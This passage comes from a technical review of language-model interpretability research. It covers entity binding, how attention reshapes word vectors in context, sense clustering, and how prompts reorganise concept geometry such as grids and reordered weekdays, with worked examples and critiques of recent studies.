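| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question about | Tim | Ann |

They saved the hidden state of the last token in the second text, just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the run on the first text. If the patched state carries a position, it points to the second person, and the model should output "jam". If it carries the name "Ann", the output should be "ale", and if it carries a pointer to "pie", the output should be "pie".

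All three effects occurred. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list, but in Gemma-2-2B it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from neighbouring groups, as if the model represented the position only roughly. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that models confuse binding vectors that lie close together, although neither study shows that the cause is the same. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when it was the first.

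The patch could also have produced "pie" by copying the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer, "cod", did not occur in the first. Patching the same layer no longer made the model output the second text's answer, as expected if that layer holds a pointer, because the first text had no "cod" for it to point to. Patching the next layer, where the model has already retrieved the answer, did make it output "cod".

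They then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of each item $i$ in the list:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_{\text{lex}}\,[i=i_L]+w_{\text{ref}}\,[i=i_R]$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items that the position, word and pointer identify. Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. $N$ is a bell curve centered on the position, with width $\sigma$. The width and the weights $w_{\text{lex}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ all depend on the place in the list.

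When the formula was fitted to Gemma-2-2B on a task about music, its probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. Using position alone gave 0.44, which is worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50). Replacing the bell curve with a single exact position lowered the full formula's score to about 0.85. The 0.95 is for probabilities averaged over 150 patched runs for each combination of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, so the formula may predict individual answers less well.

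The balance between the mechanisms also changed when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put unrelated sentences between the groups. The formula still worked well with a little filler, but as they added more, the lexical mechanism weakened and positional information became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

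## How attention changes a word's vector to fit its context

At any given layer, "bank" has one hidden state, which is a single point in the embedding space. Attention moves that point in one direction in a sentence about a river and in another in a sentence about a loan. The claim that context selects active regions of the space therefore describes attention poorly.

"Active" has a literal meaning for the features of a sparse autoencoder. In the basic design, each feature is active for all hidden states on one side of a flat boundary, so a "rivers" feature becomes active if context moves the hidden state for "bank" to that side. The feature's activity describes where the vector now lies, but the feature is part of the autoencoder, not the language model.

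### Moving "bank" in two dimensions

Suppose a model has only two dimensions, one for water and one for money, and that "bank" starts out halfway between them at (1, 1). The other hidden states are (0, 0) for "the", (3, 0) for "river" and (0, 3) for "loan". To keep the arithmetic short, let the query and key matrices leave every vector unchanged, and let the combined value-output matrix be

$$W_V W_O=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

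This matrix turns $(a,b)$ into $\left(\frac{a-b}{2},\frac{b-a}{2}\right)$, so the head copies only the difference between water and money. For "the river bank", the head does the following calculation at "bank":

| Word | Dot product with "bank" | Divided by √2 | Weight after softmax | Vector the head copies | Weight × vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| river | 3 | 2.12 | 0.62 | (1.5, −1.5) | (0.93, −0.93) |
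| bank | 2 | 1.41 | 0.31 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The exponentials of the scores in the softmax step are 1, 8.34 and 4.11, which add up to 13.46. The last column adds up to (0.93, −0.93), and adding this to the vector for "bank" moves it from (1, 1) to (1.93, 0.07). If "loan" replaces "river", the vector moves to (0.07, 1.93) instead. The two uses of "bank" started with the same vector, and their vectors now have a cosine similarity of 0.07.

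If the context is mixed, with both "river" and "loan" before "bank", each of those two words gets a weight of 0.38. Their contributions cancel, so "bank" stays at (1, 1), between the two.

### When the clue comes later

In "The bank of the river was muddy", a decoder-only model can't use the later word "river" to adjust "bank" at any layer, so in the example above the vector would stay at (1, 1). The model can still work out the sense at a later token such as "was", whose hidden state can combine information from "bank" and "river". An unresolved vector for "bank" therefore doesn't mean the model has misread the sentence.

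In an encoder model such as RoBERTa, a token's vector changes as the sentence gets longer. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, fed sentences to RoBERTa one word at a time and recorded how far a chosen token's vector moved with each addition. They used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation, as "The old man the boat" does. The movement was disrupted around the part of the sentence that exposes the mistake, then recovered. Even the first word's vector, which would not change at all in a decoder-only model, showed this pattern.

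### One word in many sentences

Ethayarajh measured how much context changes a word's hidden state by averaging the cosine similarity between the word's hidden states in different sentences. An average of 1 means context makes no difference. After a correction for anisotropy, the average fell from lower to higher layers in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2's last layer, the hidden states for two uses of the same word were almost as different as those for two unrelated words.

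The vectors for function words such as "the", "of" and "to" varied more across contexts than those for almost any other words. This is good evidence against the idea that attention selects from a short list of stored senses, because "the" has few senses. How much a word's vector varies seems to depend more on the variety of contexts the word appears in than on its number of meanings.

Ethayarajh also reports that a single vector explains less than 5% of the variation in a word's hidden states, on average. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, which divides the largest squared singular value by the sum of all the squared singular values. For vectors of similar length, the result can't be lower than their average cosine. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, random words have an average cosine of about 0.6 and uses of the same word are more alike, so the share should be above roughly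 60%, but the reported share before correction is only around 30%. The calculation may have subtracted each word's average vector first. That average is a static embedding, so the 5% would then be weak evidence of how well a static embedding could replace the hidden states.

### Sense clusters in BERT

A word's hidden states can vary a lot and still form clusters. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) plotted a word's hidden states from 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and saw separate groups for different senses, such as three meanings of "die". They made the plots with UMAP, which can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so their numerical test is better evidence. They averaged BERT's vectors for each sense in a labelled training set, then assigned each new use of a word the sense with the nearest average. This method scored 71.1 out of 100, compared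 with 64.8 for always choosing the word's most common sense.

A similar method assigns a word the sense most common among its nearest neighbours. Wiedemann and colleagues used it in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) and set new records on two standard tests, according to *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021).

After reduction to 128 dimensions, word vectors still scored 71.2 with a trained linear map and 69.6 with a random one. Coenen and colleagues suggest from the trained map's score that sense information may occupy a small part of the space. But random maps preserve distances fairly well, so most of this result doesn't require a special subspace for senses. The gap was larger at 32 dimensions, where the trained map scored 68.0 and the random one 64.6.

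Coenen and colleagues also tested how mixed context affects a word's vector. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". For each use of the word, they divided its vector's cosine similarity to the average vector for the right sense by its cosine similarity to the average vector for the wrong sense. In the last layer, joining the sentences lowered the mean ratio from 1.43 to 1.28 and raised the share of vectors closer to the wrong sense from 2.43% to 8.23%. Adding a random sentence instead had no such effect.

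The words that changed sides can't account for most of the fall. They made up about 6% of the words, so each of their ratios would have had to drop by about 2.6 to lower the mean by 0.15. Most of the change must come from words that moved toward the wrong sense without reaching it, like "bank" between "river" and "loan".

### Newer models and the choice of layer

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied three decoder-only models. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between a word's hidden states in two sentences that use the word in unrelated senses.

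| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers. When Scott and colleagues converted each layer's hidden states into next-token predictions, the predictions for the two sentences kept diverging up to the late layers. The researchers conclude that the models preserve the distinction between senses even as the difference measured by cosine shrinks.

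This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate word senses. One pair of sentences is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The models computed the hidden states of "bank" without using the later words "river" and "deposit", so the distance between those states reflects whatever came earlier. The control compared words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances. But those sentences contain the same words, so the control doesn't show how far apart two uses of a word with the same sense would be in unrelated sentences.

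Scott and colleagues also copied a word's whole hidden state from one sentence into the other. When they did this in late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the source sentence. This match is nearly guaranteed if they read the predictions at the copied word's position, because little computation remains after a late layer. In one of their example pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the sentences are identical up to "bank", so swapping the hidden states of "bank" can't change anything.

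Another test gave a different result for the middle layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to identify word senses at each layer of two versions of Gemma-12B, choosing among the 1,000 most frequent senses. Accuracy fell at intermediate depths and partly recovered later, but the later layers didn't outperform the earlier ones. The two results need not conflict. A probe can score well in early layers by using the word's identity to predict its usual sense, but word identity doesn't help when the test measures the distance between two uses of the same word.

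### How disambiguation develops in Pythia

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, avoided the problem of word order by using only nouns directly preceded by the clue to their meaning, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". People had rated how related the noun's two uses were in each of 504 sentence pairs, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for the same sense. For each layer, Rivière and Trott tested how well the cosine distance between the noun's two vectors predicted these ratings, using R², the share of the variation in ratings that the distances explain.

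They applied this to the Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The model with 14 million parameters ended with an R² of 0.15, the one with 410 million reached 0.524, and the best, with 6.9 billion, reached 0.598. Agreement between people was 0.64.

The scores jumped around training steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. By step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, the 14M model had nearly reached its final score. Larger models kept improving for much longer.

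Rivière and Trott then looked for attention heads whose weight from the noun to the clue rose along with the score. Two heads in layer 3 of the 14M model stood out. At the end of training, head 2 gave the clue an average weight of 0.76. The clue was always the word just before the noun, so a head that simply attended to the previous word would give the same result. To check for this, they also tested phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb". Head 2 now gave most of its weight to "of", so it seems to copy mainly from the previous word. This helps with "friendly lamb" but is a much simpler function than disambiguation. Head 1 still gave weight to "friendly" in the longer phrase. When the clue was a verb or another noun, mostly different heads became important.

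Several heads in the 410M model, including head 14 in layer 1, worked more generally. They gave the clue substantial weight whether it was next to the noun or further away, and whether it was an adjective, a noun or a verb.

To test causation, Rivière and Trott set the heads' query and key matrices to zero. This makes all scores equal, so a head copies evenly from every available position instead of favouring the clue. In a second version, they replaced the matrices with those from the first training step. For comparison, they made the same changes to other heads in the same layers.

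| Model | Heads tested | Extra loss in R² with zeros | Extra loss in R² with first-step matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M, layer 3 | Heads 1 and 2, separately and together | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 410M, average over layers | Six heads with the most general behaviour | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The 14M model's full score was only 0.15, so a loss of 0.03 is substantial. In the 410M model, the effect was tiny on average and absent in layer 24, where the score was highest. That model has 384 heads, and others may serve the same function. The six heads were also chosen because they worked across many kinds of clue, so they may not be the most important ones when the clue is an adjective directly before a noun.

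Rivière and Trott repeated the analysis on nine more versions of the 14M model, each trained from different random starting values. In all of them, the score and the heads' weights again changed most at about the same point in training. The head with the highest weight on the clue was in layer 3 in about half of the versions and in layer 4 in the rest, so the same kind of head may be in different layers in different trained models.

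These ablations show that particular heads help arrange the vectors in a way that matches human judgements. They don't show how much worse the model's predictions become, since R² is based on distances between hidden states, not on the model's output. Rivière and Trott also leave open whether these heads are specific to ambiguous words. The same heads might adjust the vectors of unambiguous words, such as "pork" in "marinated pork".

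### Words that absorb context and words that stay stable

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, looked for what the words that change most have in common. They put 800 words into 150 questions, such as one about the gender a word suggests, and measured how far each word moved the model's answers from the average answer. Names of famous people and other specific or rare words usually had larger effects. Cho and colleagues describe such words as carrying more information.

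Cho and colleagues then put every word into the same 128 sentence templates and compared its hidden states. In Llama 3.2-1B, the hidden states of less informative words varied more from sentence to sentence. They conclude that these words absorb context, while informative words stay stable and act as sources of it. This fits Ethayarajh's result for function words.

Cosine can't fully establish that a stable word absorbs less, though. Suppose a word's own contribution to its hidden state has length $s$, and every context adds a part of length $c$ at right angles to it and to the parts from other contexts. The cosine between two uses is

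$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+c^2}$$

With $c=2$, it is 0.69 for a word with $s=3$ and 0.20 for a word with $s=1$. Context adds a vector of the same length to both words, but the first looks far more stable because its starting vector was longer. Comparing the lengths of the added vectors would distinguish between the two explanations.

Context also affects some uninformative words more than others. Cho and colleagues placed one word before another, as in "Newton, he", saved the second word's hidden state, and inserted it into separate questions to see how the answers changed. Male names changed "he" more than "she", and singular nouns changed "is" more than "are".

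Researchers traced one such effect to an attention head in layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B. When "pumpkin" appears after "Halloween", this head gives "Halloween" a high weight and copies related information from it, which shifts the vector for "pumpkin" toward the holiday. To find out what the head responds to, the researchers broke its combined query-key matrix into pairs of directions. One pair matched festival words with seasonal events, and removing that pair weakened the link between "pumpkin" and "Halloween".

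### What attention weights leave out

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued against treating attention weights as an explanation of what a model used. They studied text classifiers built from recurrent networks with an attention layer, and found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction.

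Wiegreffe and Pinter objected the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the model fixed, which doesn't produce a complete alternative model. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to use different weights, those weights were less useful than the original ones in a simpler test model, so the original weights had captured something about the task.

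Both sides can be right because they expect different things from an explanation. Attention weights can show which words matter even if other weights would produce the same answer. In the "bank" example, swapping the weights of "the" and "bank" would not change the head's output, because the head copies a zero vector from both.

The same example shows why the weight alone is a poor measure of influence. "Bank" gets 31% of the weight but contributes nothing to the update. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the vector that each position actually adds:

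$$\|a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O\|$$

This gives 1.32 for "river" and 0 for the other two words. In BERT, they found that separator tokens and punctuation often had high weights but short vectors, so these tokens had much less influence than their weights would lead one to expect. The correction is still incomplete because vectors can cancel. When "river" and "loan" both precede "bank", each adds a vector of length 0.81, but the two vectors sum to zero.

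The most extreme case is the attention sink, a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of a head's weight whatever it means. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight when nothing in the text is relevant. It can get nearly the same effect by placing most of its weight on a token from which it copies almost nothing.

Suppose the text about the river bank begins with such a token, with a score of 4 and a zero vector to copy. Since $e^4\approx54.6$, the token takes 80% of the weight and leaves "river" with 12%. "Bank" moves only to (1.18, 0.82), but all of that movement still comes from "river". A plot of the weights would show the head attending mostly to the first token. Cho and colleagues removed the sink before plotting their attention scores.

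### What feed-forward layers add

Context can affect a word's vector only through attention, because no other part of a standard transformer moves information between positions. But the feed-forward layer that follows receives the updated vector, so it can also change the vector in ways that depend on context.

The example can include a single feed-forward detector. Its activation is the first coordinate minus the second, minus 1, or zero if the result is negative. The detector adds (2, 0) multiplied by its activation to the vector. At the original (1, 1), the detector is inactive. After "river" moves "bank" to (1.93, 0.07), the activation is 0.86, and the detector moves the vector to (3.65, 0.07). In the loan sentence, the activation stays at zero. The feed-forward layer has increased the difference between the two senses without taking input from any other word's vector. Here "active" describes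 something in the model itself, but that thing is the detector, not a region of the space.

In experiments on other tasks, feed-forward layers performed this kind of computation, such as turning "Poland" into "Warsaw" in GPT-2 Medium and helping to add intervals to months in Llama-3.1-8B.

The evidence from training is less direct. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents, and varied how many of the documents were on the same subject as the question. Training with more same-subject documents improved accuracy when the test documents supported the right answer, but reduced it when they supported a wrong answer or when the test included no documents. It also shifted the gradients, the signals used to adjust a model's parameters, from feed-forward layers toward attention.

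Uzunoglu and colleagues take this to mean that models rely more on attention when the answer is in the context and more on feed-forward layers when they have to store it. On that view, understanding "river bank" would need both, with attention supplying "river" and feed-forward layers supplying facts about river banks. However, the size of a gradient during training doesn't show what a layer does to an ambiguous word when the model runs. A direct test would run the model on "the river bank" and "the loan bank", swap only the feed-forward outputs at "bank", and measure how far the predictions for each phrase shift toward those for the other.

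## When the prompt redefines how concepts are arranged

A model trained on ordinary text represents the weekdays as a circle in their usual order. A prompt can contradict that order, for example by saying that Monday now comes after Wednesday. Experiments since 2025 have found that the model either keeps its original circle and treats the new order as one more fact, or rearranges its hidden states to fit. The outcome depends on the model, the kind of prompt and the token at which researchers measured the hidden states.

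### Familiar words on a hidden grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk over the grid, moving one step up, down, left or right at a time, and wrote down the word at each stop. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only this list of words and measured its accuracy as the total probability it gave to words next to the current one on the grid.

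To show how the model arranged the words, each word's hidden states were averaged over the latest 50 words of the walk, and the first two principal components were plotted. As the walk got longer, the grid appeared in the plot. In a second task, the words formed a ring and the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours. "Apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides of the plot around layer 26, as on the ring.

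Because such plots can mislead, Park and colleagues also calculated the Dirichlet energy of the averaged hidden states:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\|h_i-h_j\|^2$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise, so the energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. The energy would also be zero if all the words had the same vector, but standardising the vectors gave similar, though noisier, results.

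The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues describe the reorganisation as sudden, but they fitted the break to the accuracy, not to the arrangement of the vectors. On larger grids, the break occurred only after longer walks.

Another experiment tested whether the model uses the arrangement, by moving the current word's hidden state to another word's position along the first two components. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random vector. Using three components raised this to 68%. The arrangement therefore has some causal effect on the predictions but doesn't fully explain them.

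### Copying neighbours or inferring a grid

A model could do well on this task without representing a grid. Some attention heads, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. In a random walk on the grid, that word is always a neighbour of the current one.

Park and colleagues compared Llama's accuracy with that of a model that only copies. If a graph has $n$ words, the chance that the current word has already appeared among $l$ randomly drawn words is

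$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$$

With 50 words, this is 64% after 50 draws and 87% after 100. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, which doesn't match this curve. But the formula assumes that the model copies perfectly after seeing a word once, and a less reliable copier would also improve more slowly. On hexagonal grids, Llama generally did worse than the formula predicts.

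Simple copying could also produce the picture. Suppose each word on a ring starts with its own vector $e_i$, at right angles to all the others, and that one head adds the vector of the preceding word. In a random walk, each of a word's two neighbours precedes it about half the time, so its average hidden state is

$$h_i=e_i+\tfrac12 e_{i-1}+\tfrac12 e_{i+1}$$

Neighbouring words then have a cosine of 0.67, words two steps apart 0.17, and words further apart 0. Since the cosine depends only on the number of steps between two words, the first two components form a circle for the same reason that the months do, without any part of the model computing the shape of the ring. This account doesn't explain why the arrangement gets clearer as the context grows, because such a head could work from the start of the context.

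Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks over two competing graphs. At intermediate mixtures, the hidden states contained both arrangements in separate subspaces. Patching hidden states in late layers transferred the model's preference for one graph almost completely. Steering also shifted predictions in the intended direction, while control vectors matched in length or built from shuffled labels did not. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model infers structure and copies at the same time. The interventions are good evidence that the model uses information about which graph applies. Finding both arrangements is weaker evidence of inference, since copying from a mixed walk might leave traces of both.

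A more direct test is whether a model can predict a step it has never seen. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned four words instead of one to each position on a four-by-four grid. Each time the walk reached a position, one of its four words appeared at random. They kept certain pairs of words from neighbouring positions out of the walk, then tested Gemma-2-27B on those pairs. After a long walk, the model scored the unseen neighbours well above words from elsewhere on the grid, but below neighbours it had seen.

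The model couldn't have copied those steps, but the four words at each position belonged to one category, such as animals or food. If "cat" had often come before "bread", the model could have guessed that "dog" might too, just because "cat" and "dog" are similar. Repeating the test with four unrelated words at each position would rule out this explanation.

### Encoding a structure without being able to use it

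*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the grid result in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo-2-13B, then tested what the models could do with the learned representations. The study arranged words on grids or lines with 16 or 25 positions.

The first task was to name a valid next word. In one version, the walk was in the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, after several formatting tokens. The models did the first version reliably but struggled with the second, even though their hidden states reflected the grid or line about equally well in both. Longer walks didn't improve their performance on the second version.

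Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert, meaning the model encodes them but can't use them for a new purpose. Copying offers a simpler explanation for this task. When the model continues a walk, the last token is a word from the grid, and an induction head can look up what followed that word earlier in the walk. In the other version of the task, the last token is a formatting token that never occurred in the walk, so the same head has nothing useful to match.

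In the second task, adaptive world modelling, the prompt continues after the walk with pairs of words related by a rule, such as moving two positions down the grid. The model then has to apply the rule to a new word, which requires more than copying. On the four-by-four grid, the open models got about 40% right for both one-step and two-step rules.

Those scores are close to what guessing would achieve. For the one-step rule, picking any neighbour seen in the walk gives 33.3%. The two-step rule has only eight valid pairs on this grid, and the prompt shows six of them, which use 12 of the 16 words. A model that avoided those 12 words and the word in the question would be guessing among the remaining three, and would also be right a third of the time.

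The models did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, and some scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid. They could therefore work out the rule when they had the layout. In the hidden states, words in the example pairs reflected the grid less clearly than the same words did during the walk, so the structure had partly faded where the model needed it. The main problem may be that the model doesn't carry the structure over to the new task, rather than that it fails to use what it has encoded. Lepori and colleagues didn't alter the hidden states, and an experiment that does so is still needed to decide between these explanations.

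They also tested four closed reasoning models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Many did markedly better than the open models on lines, where the prompt gave 1,500 pairs of neighbours, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids, where it gave a walk of 1,500 words. When the prompt described the layout, both Gemini models scored near 100%, so they could apply the rule once they had the layout. When asked what had generated a walk, the models often identified a grid of the right size.

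Written reasoning did not help consistently. Limiting it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, but turning it off sometimes raised Flash's. All four models are from 2025, so their failure on grids is weak evidence about today's strongest models.

### A new order for the week

Weekdays, unlike random words, have a usual order that can conflict with the one in the prompt. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a new order around a ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from it. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the usual order, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the usual order at first but came to follow the new one after enough examples. The arrangement that accounts for most of the variation in the hidden states therefore need not be the one that determines the model's answer.

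In their preprint *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026), two researchers at the company Zenity, tested eight models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In each prompt, they said that the calendar had been redefined, explicitly listed the days in their new order, and asked a question such as which day comes two steps after Monday.

For each day, the researchers averaged the hidden state of the prompt's last token over 36 questions, three-quarters of the way through the layers. They used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between these averages with the number of steps between days, once in the new order and once in the usual one. In Gemma-31B, the rank correlation was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the usual one, averaged over ten reorderings. Qwen-9B's averages still followed the usual order (0.44, against 0.10 for the new one), and Llama-8B's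 formed no usable map, with a correlation of 0.08 for the new order.

Several controls support the result in the larger models:

- With the usual order in the prompt, the correlations in Gemma-31B swapped, to −0.10 for the reordered week and 0.87 for the usual one.
- Shuffling which day had which vector rarely gave a correlation as high as the real one (p at most 0.005 in Gemma-31B and 0.008 in Qwen-27B).
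- The new order still dominated when the prompt only mentioned a day or asked for a short story about it.
- A prompt that arranged the same seven days as a family tree produced layers by depth instead of a ring.

These controls show that the prompt changes the arrangement, but a model could score 0.87 without representing the order of the whole week. Suppose the last hidden state contains only a vector for the day in the question and one for the day that follows it in the new order, with different days at right angles. Consecutive days then share one vector and have a cosine of 0.5, while all other pairs have a cosine of 0. The rank correlation with distances around the ring is $\sqrt{0.75}$, which also rounds to 0.87.

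The models' answers fit this more modest picture. Gemma-31B was always right about the next day, but when it had to answer immediately, it got only 57% of questions of one to six steps right. When the prompt made it go through the order one step at a time, it got every question right. It seems the model can find a day's immediate neighbours but has to repeat the process to go further.

### Replacing the day in the question

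David and Fomin used activation patching to test whether models use the new order. While a model processed a question about Monday, they replaced the hidden state of "Monday" with that of another day, such as Thursday, saved from a prompt with the same order. They then checked whether the model answered with the day after Thursday in that order. With 42 possible replacements among the seven days and two reorderings, they ran 84 trials per model.

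In Gemma-31B, all the answers followed the replacement, and the model gave the next day in whichever order the prompt used, new or usual. A random vector of the same length had the expected effect only 14% of the time, which is chance level. Writing the saved state over a neighbouring token worked only in the earliest layers.

The table compares these results with the arrangement of the hidden states. The patching figures come from whichever layer gave the largest effect.

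| Model | Correlation with new order | Correlation with usual order | Patching works, new order in prompt | Patching works, usual order in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 89% | 100% |
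| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 73% | 100% |

David and Fomin conclude that the model computes its answer from a map built on demand rather than looking it up. Their test rules out a fixed table of which day follows which, because the same replacement gave different answers in different contexts. But the prompt listed the new order, so the model could have found the replacement day in that list and copied the next item.

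The patch also changed a different token from the one that showed the new arrangement. In Gemma-31B, the hidden state at the day's token still reflected the usual order, and the new order appeared only toward the end of the sentence. The patch therefore shows that the model uses the day's token to identify the day and then applies the order in the prompt. It doesn't show that the ring at the last token determines the answer, and David and Fomin acknowledge they haven't identified which direction in the space produces the effect.

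Qwen-9B's results give reason to doubt that the ring is necessary. Its hidden states stayed closer to the usual order of the week, yet 89% of its patched answers followed the new order. In the smaller models, patching worked only in early layers, where replacing the hidden state of "Monday" is much like changing the word in the question. Even so, Qwen-9B must have produced the right next day without the arrangement that David and Fomin measured in larger models.

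### Why the weekday experiments disagree

In one study, the usual arrangement of the days of the week remained in the leading components, while in the other it almost disappeared. The studies differ in at least three ways, each of which could explain some of the conflict.

Park and colleagues gave the model examples and left it to infer the ring, while David and Fomin stated the order directly. In a similar comparison by Lepori and colleagues, models did much better when the layout was written out than when they had to infer it from a random walk.

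The researchers also measured different tokens. Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the weekday tokens, and at those tokens the usual order persisted in Gemma-31B too. The results agree there, and a study that measured only the last token would miss the usual order.

The third difference is the model. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the first study, was the one that built no usable map in the second. Size alone doesn't explain the results, because Gemma-E2B followed the new order far more closely than the larger Qwen-9B did. When the prompt reordered the months instead of the days, Qwen-9B's correlation was 0.60 with the new order and 0.19 with the usual one. Giving the same models both kinds of prompt and measuring both tokens each time would separate these explanations.

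### Straighter paths in some tasks

Context can also change the path that hidden states take from one token to the next. Hosseini and colleagues measured how sharply this path bends. If $x_k$ is the hidden state at position $k$ in some layer and $v_k=x_{k+1}-x_k$ is the step to the next position, the bend is the angle

$$c_k=\arccos\frac{v_k\cdot v_{k+1}}{\|v_k\|\,\|v_{k+1}\|}$$

An angle of 0° means that three hidden states lie in order on a straight line. Three unrelated vectors of equal length, at right angles to each other, give 120°. Straightening is the drop in the average angle from the first layer to a given layer. The idea is that a straighter path makes the next hidden state easier to predict, because the model can continue in the same direction.

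In Gemma-2-27B, ordinary text had the straightest paths in the middle layers, and shuffling the words removed much of the effect. Paths for walks on a six-by-six grid also became straighter as the context grew, and the scores for valid next words rose. The correlation between straightening and those scores was 0.99, but it comes from averages at only five context lengths. Two quantities that both rise steadily with context would correlate strongly even if neither affected the other.

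Question-and-answer prompts gave a different result. When the prompt listed examples such as "Latvia" with the answer "Riga", the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the path through the answers did not, even though the analysis included only correct ones. On multiple-choice riddles, the path through the answer became less straight between the first example and the eighth.

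Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models learn from context in several ways, only some of which straighten the path. The results are consistent with this, and they show that a model can answer correctly without straighter answer paths. Alternatively, straightening may mostly track how predictable each token is, since a repeated template is much more predictable than the answer to a new riddle.

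### One context, many different shifts

A context can also emphasise one aspect of a word without giving it new neighbours. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 words into a neutral phrase ("Thinking of the following concept") and into five others, including one about a word's sensory properties. For each word $w$ and context $\tau$, they calculated how far the context moved its hidden state from the neutral one:

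$$\phi(w,\tau)=r(w,\tau)-r(w,\tau_0)$$

The directions and lengths of these displacements varied from word to word in all the models tested, so a context did not add the same vector to every word. The direction of greatest variation accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance, and Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates.

The shifts have more in common than that suggests. The typical angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was about 38° to 50°, whereas unrelated directions would be close to 90° apart. At those angles, roughly 40% to 60% of a displacement's squared length lies along the average direction. A single vector for "think about sensory properties" would therefore be a rough but useful approximation.

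The rest of the variation is related to properties of the words. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less. These correlations were modest, with absolute values of 0.41 or below.

The "shared geometry" of the title is a similarity between models. Hu and colleagues predicted how a context would move a new word in Llama-3.1-8B by averaging the displacements of other words in Llama. They gave more weight to words whose displacements were similar to the new word's in Qwen2.5-7B. These predictions were clearly better than ones with shuffled weights, which suggests that a context that moves "apple" and "pear" in similar ways in one model tends to do so in another. But the predictions could also be better because the same words are similar in both models even without that context. Weights taken from word2vec would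 be a harder baseline than shuffled ones.

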